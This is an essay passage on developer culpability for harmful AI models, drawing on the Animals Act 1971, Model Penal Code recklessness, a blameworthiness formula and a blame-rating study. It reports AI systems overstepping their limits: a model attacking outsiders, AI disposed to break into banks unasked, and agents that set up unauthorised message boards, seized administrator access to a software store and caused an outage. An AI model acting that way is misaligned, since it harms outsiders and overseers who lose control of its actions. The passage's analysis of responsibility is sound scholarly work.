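A company that releases a model knowing of its bad disposition has done something, so people can blame the company for that act without accepting the counterfactual view. Similarly, under the Animals Act 1971 in English law, the keeper of an ordinary dog can be liable for an injury if he knew that this dog had unusual characteristics that made the injury likely. To hold him liable, the court doesn't have to decide whether the dog was to blame.

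The Act requires an injury, but someone can be blameworthy without causing one. The Model Penal Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and makes it an offence to recklessly put others in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. That offence may not apply to a software company, but it describes the wrong well. A company is culpable if it releases a model that it knows is disposed to cause serious harm in conditions the model is likely to meet, when it could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.

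Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can apply here if the release is treated as the act. Suppose a release carries a 30% chance that the model will attack an outsider within a year, and a delay to add stronger controls would reduce this to 5%. If the delay costs 20 units more and *N* is 100, the company's degree of blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The formula does not measure how bad the outcome is, so a degree of 0.2 for an attack on a hospital may be far worse than 0.56 for a minor leak.

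A company rarely knows its model's disposition so precisely. Astra's attack rate, for example, depended heavily on how clearly its instructions set the limits. A developer who learned this and released the model with clear limits and good monitoring would be much less culpable than one who ignored it. Culpability also depends on whether the test found a capability or a propensity. If a model is merely able to break into banks, a thief still has to ask it to, but if it tends to do so unasked, the company can't pass much of the blame to a user who only wanted help with his accounts.

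A developer could try to avoid this knowledge by not testing. Criminal lawyers would normally treat that as negligence, which is less serious than recklessness. But participants in Carro and Lagnado's study gave the developer similar blame ratings in two versions of a story. In one, the developer discovered in testing that its AI could attack banks and released it to beat its competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. The comparison is imperfect because the user was malicious only in the first version. Still, the participants' reaction is reasonable, since a company that avoids testing because it suspects what it would find has already recognised the risk.

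The Hugging Face attack raises the same question about a model that OpenAI was only using internally. Agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, one gained administrator access to the shared software store, and on 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, fixed the weakness that had given the agents this access, and approved new experiments on 7 July. How much OpenAI was to blame for what followed depends on what its staff knew by then. Fixing the weakness was a sensible response if that was all they knew about, but if they also knew that the agents habitually searched for such weaknesses, they should have expected the agents to find another.

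In other cases, a developer may test a model carefully, release it with reasonable safeguards and still be surprised by what it does. If nobody is to blame for the resulting harm, philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. The victims should still receive compensation, and the company should withdraw or correct the model. But the lack of a human culprit isn't evidence that the model is to blame, just as a hurricane doesn't become blameworthy because nobody could have stopped it.
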